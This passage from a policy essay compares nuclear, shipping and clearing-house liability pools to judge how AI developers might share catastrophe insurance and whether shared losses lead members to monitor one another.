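Price-Anderson deals with inability to pay better than a private contract could. Every year, reactor owners must show that they could pay their premiums, for instance with a letter of credit or evidence of enough cash flow. If an owner doesn't pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf, take a claim on its property and suspend its licence. A can't suspend B's licence, so it would need a letter of credit from the start. In 2004, GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* examined how the Price-Anderson rules applied to reactors owned by limited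 liability companies, whose parent companies may not have to cover their debts. An AI developer could likewise put its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets, so A should also check which company is signing.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the best-known in the US, did not require the second layer. It cost the insurers about $71 million, and the first layer then held $140 million. Adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses, so the insurance helped victims, but this doesn't show whether it made the plant safer.

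Nuclear cover is also far cheaper than AI cover would be. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.2% of the $500 million limit. Insurers told Trout that they might charge AI developers 6% to 10% for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. In Europe, governments carry more of the cost. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes three layers of cover under the Paris Convention, a nuclear liability treaty: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from several governments together. It also warns that copying this system for AI would lead to disputes over what counts as an AI incident.

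The P&I clubs leave more of each loss with the club whose member caused it. For 2026/27, each club bears the first $10 million of a claim and the clubs share the next $90 million, with $3.25 billion of further cover above that, according to the UK P&I Club. These layers are larger than in 2018. The American Club says each club's share between $10 million and $50 million depends partly on its claims record, so a club with a careless member also pays more later. Between $50 million and $100 million, the club that brings the claim bears 7.5% of that layer before the others contribute.

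In 2024/25 the clubs together lost $354.7 million on underwriting, after record pool claims that included the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore, according to the broker Georg Duncker (2026). Investment income of $642.5 million more than covered the loss. West P&I reported that pool claims for 2025/26 were running higher still after eight months. A few big accidents can produce losses like these even if the clubs have not become careless, so a pool needs large reserves even when its members are well established and have more than a century of claims to learn from.

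Clearing houses, which guarantee trades in financial markets, put the loss on the responsible member first. If a member can't pay, the clearing house uses that member's collateral, then the member's contribution to a shared default fund, then some of its own capital, and only then the other members' contributions. This is close to Friedman's trigger, except that the money is set aside in advance.

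In September 2018, the Norwegian trader Einar Aas couldn't cover his losses on Nordic and German electricity contracts at Nasdaq Clearing. Closing his positions used up everything he had deposited and €7 million of the clearing house's own capital. The other members then lost about €107 million, roughly two-thirds of the default fund. They couldn't see his positions, so they couldn't object. The clearing house could see them and demand more collateral, but it had much less to lose. An inspector of AI developers would have a similarly weak incentive to be careful if its mistakes had no consequences for it.

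### Whether members watch one another

The best evidence on peer monitoring comes from nuclear power. After Three Mile Island, US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout's 2024 paper, drawing on histories by Rees and Gudgel, reports that observers have found INPO very effective. In one case, a utility ignored INPO's warnings until INPO took the unusual step of passing them to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

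In an essay on insurance and AI safety, Reddy claims that INPO emerged partly because operators realised that another operator's negligence could leave them owing retrospective premiums, but gives no source for this. The timing only weakly supports the claim, because the rule that makes owners guarantee these premiums dates from January 1977, and operators founded INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident more than two years later. The premiums were smaller then, so they may have become more important since. But Trout attributes the industry's self-regulation to peer pressure, fragile public trust that all operators shared, and the constant threat of government action, none of which requires operators to share liability.

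It is also impossible to say how much INPO contributed to the later improvement in safety. After the accident, the NRC tightened its rules and began requiring operators to carry insurance for cleaning up a damaged plant. Insurers' engineers were also inspecting plants. Insurance also gave INPO power over its members. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the operators' mutual and currently the only provider of that clean-up insurance, requires its members to belong to INPO, so an operator that left INPO would have had trouble keeping its licence.

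In shipping, monitoring mostly consists of each club checking its own members. The International Group of P&I Clubs' *International Group Agreement 1985* defines a shipowner's record as everything that might materially affect an underwriter's view of the risk, so the clubs expect to assess how careful an owner is as well as its claims. Shipowners get much less information. The broker Lockton complains in *Market Trends* that the clubs have become less willing to tell members about the number and size of pool claims. Afroze credits the clubs with substantially improving safety, but governments also inspect ships, and Afroze doesn't separate the two effects.

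So these schemes give little reason to expect developers to watch each other merely because they share losses. Inspection worked best where a specialist body did it, members couldn't easily leave, and a regulator could act on the findings. A and B could copy part of this by agreeing that the inspector will report any warning a developer ignores for 90 days to that developer's board and the relevant regulator. B might then show the inspector less, so the contract would also have to let the inspector choose which systems to examine.
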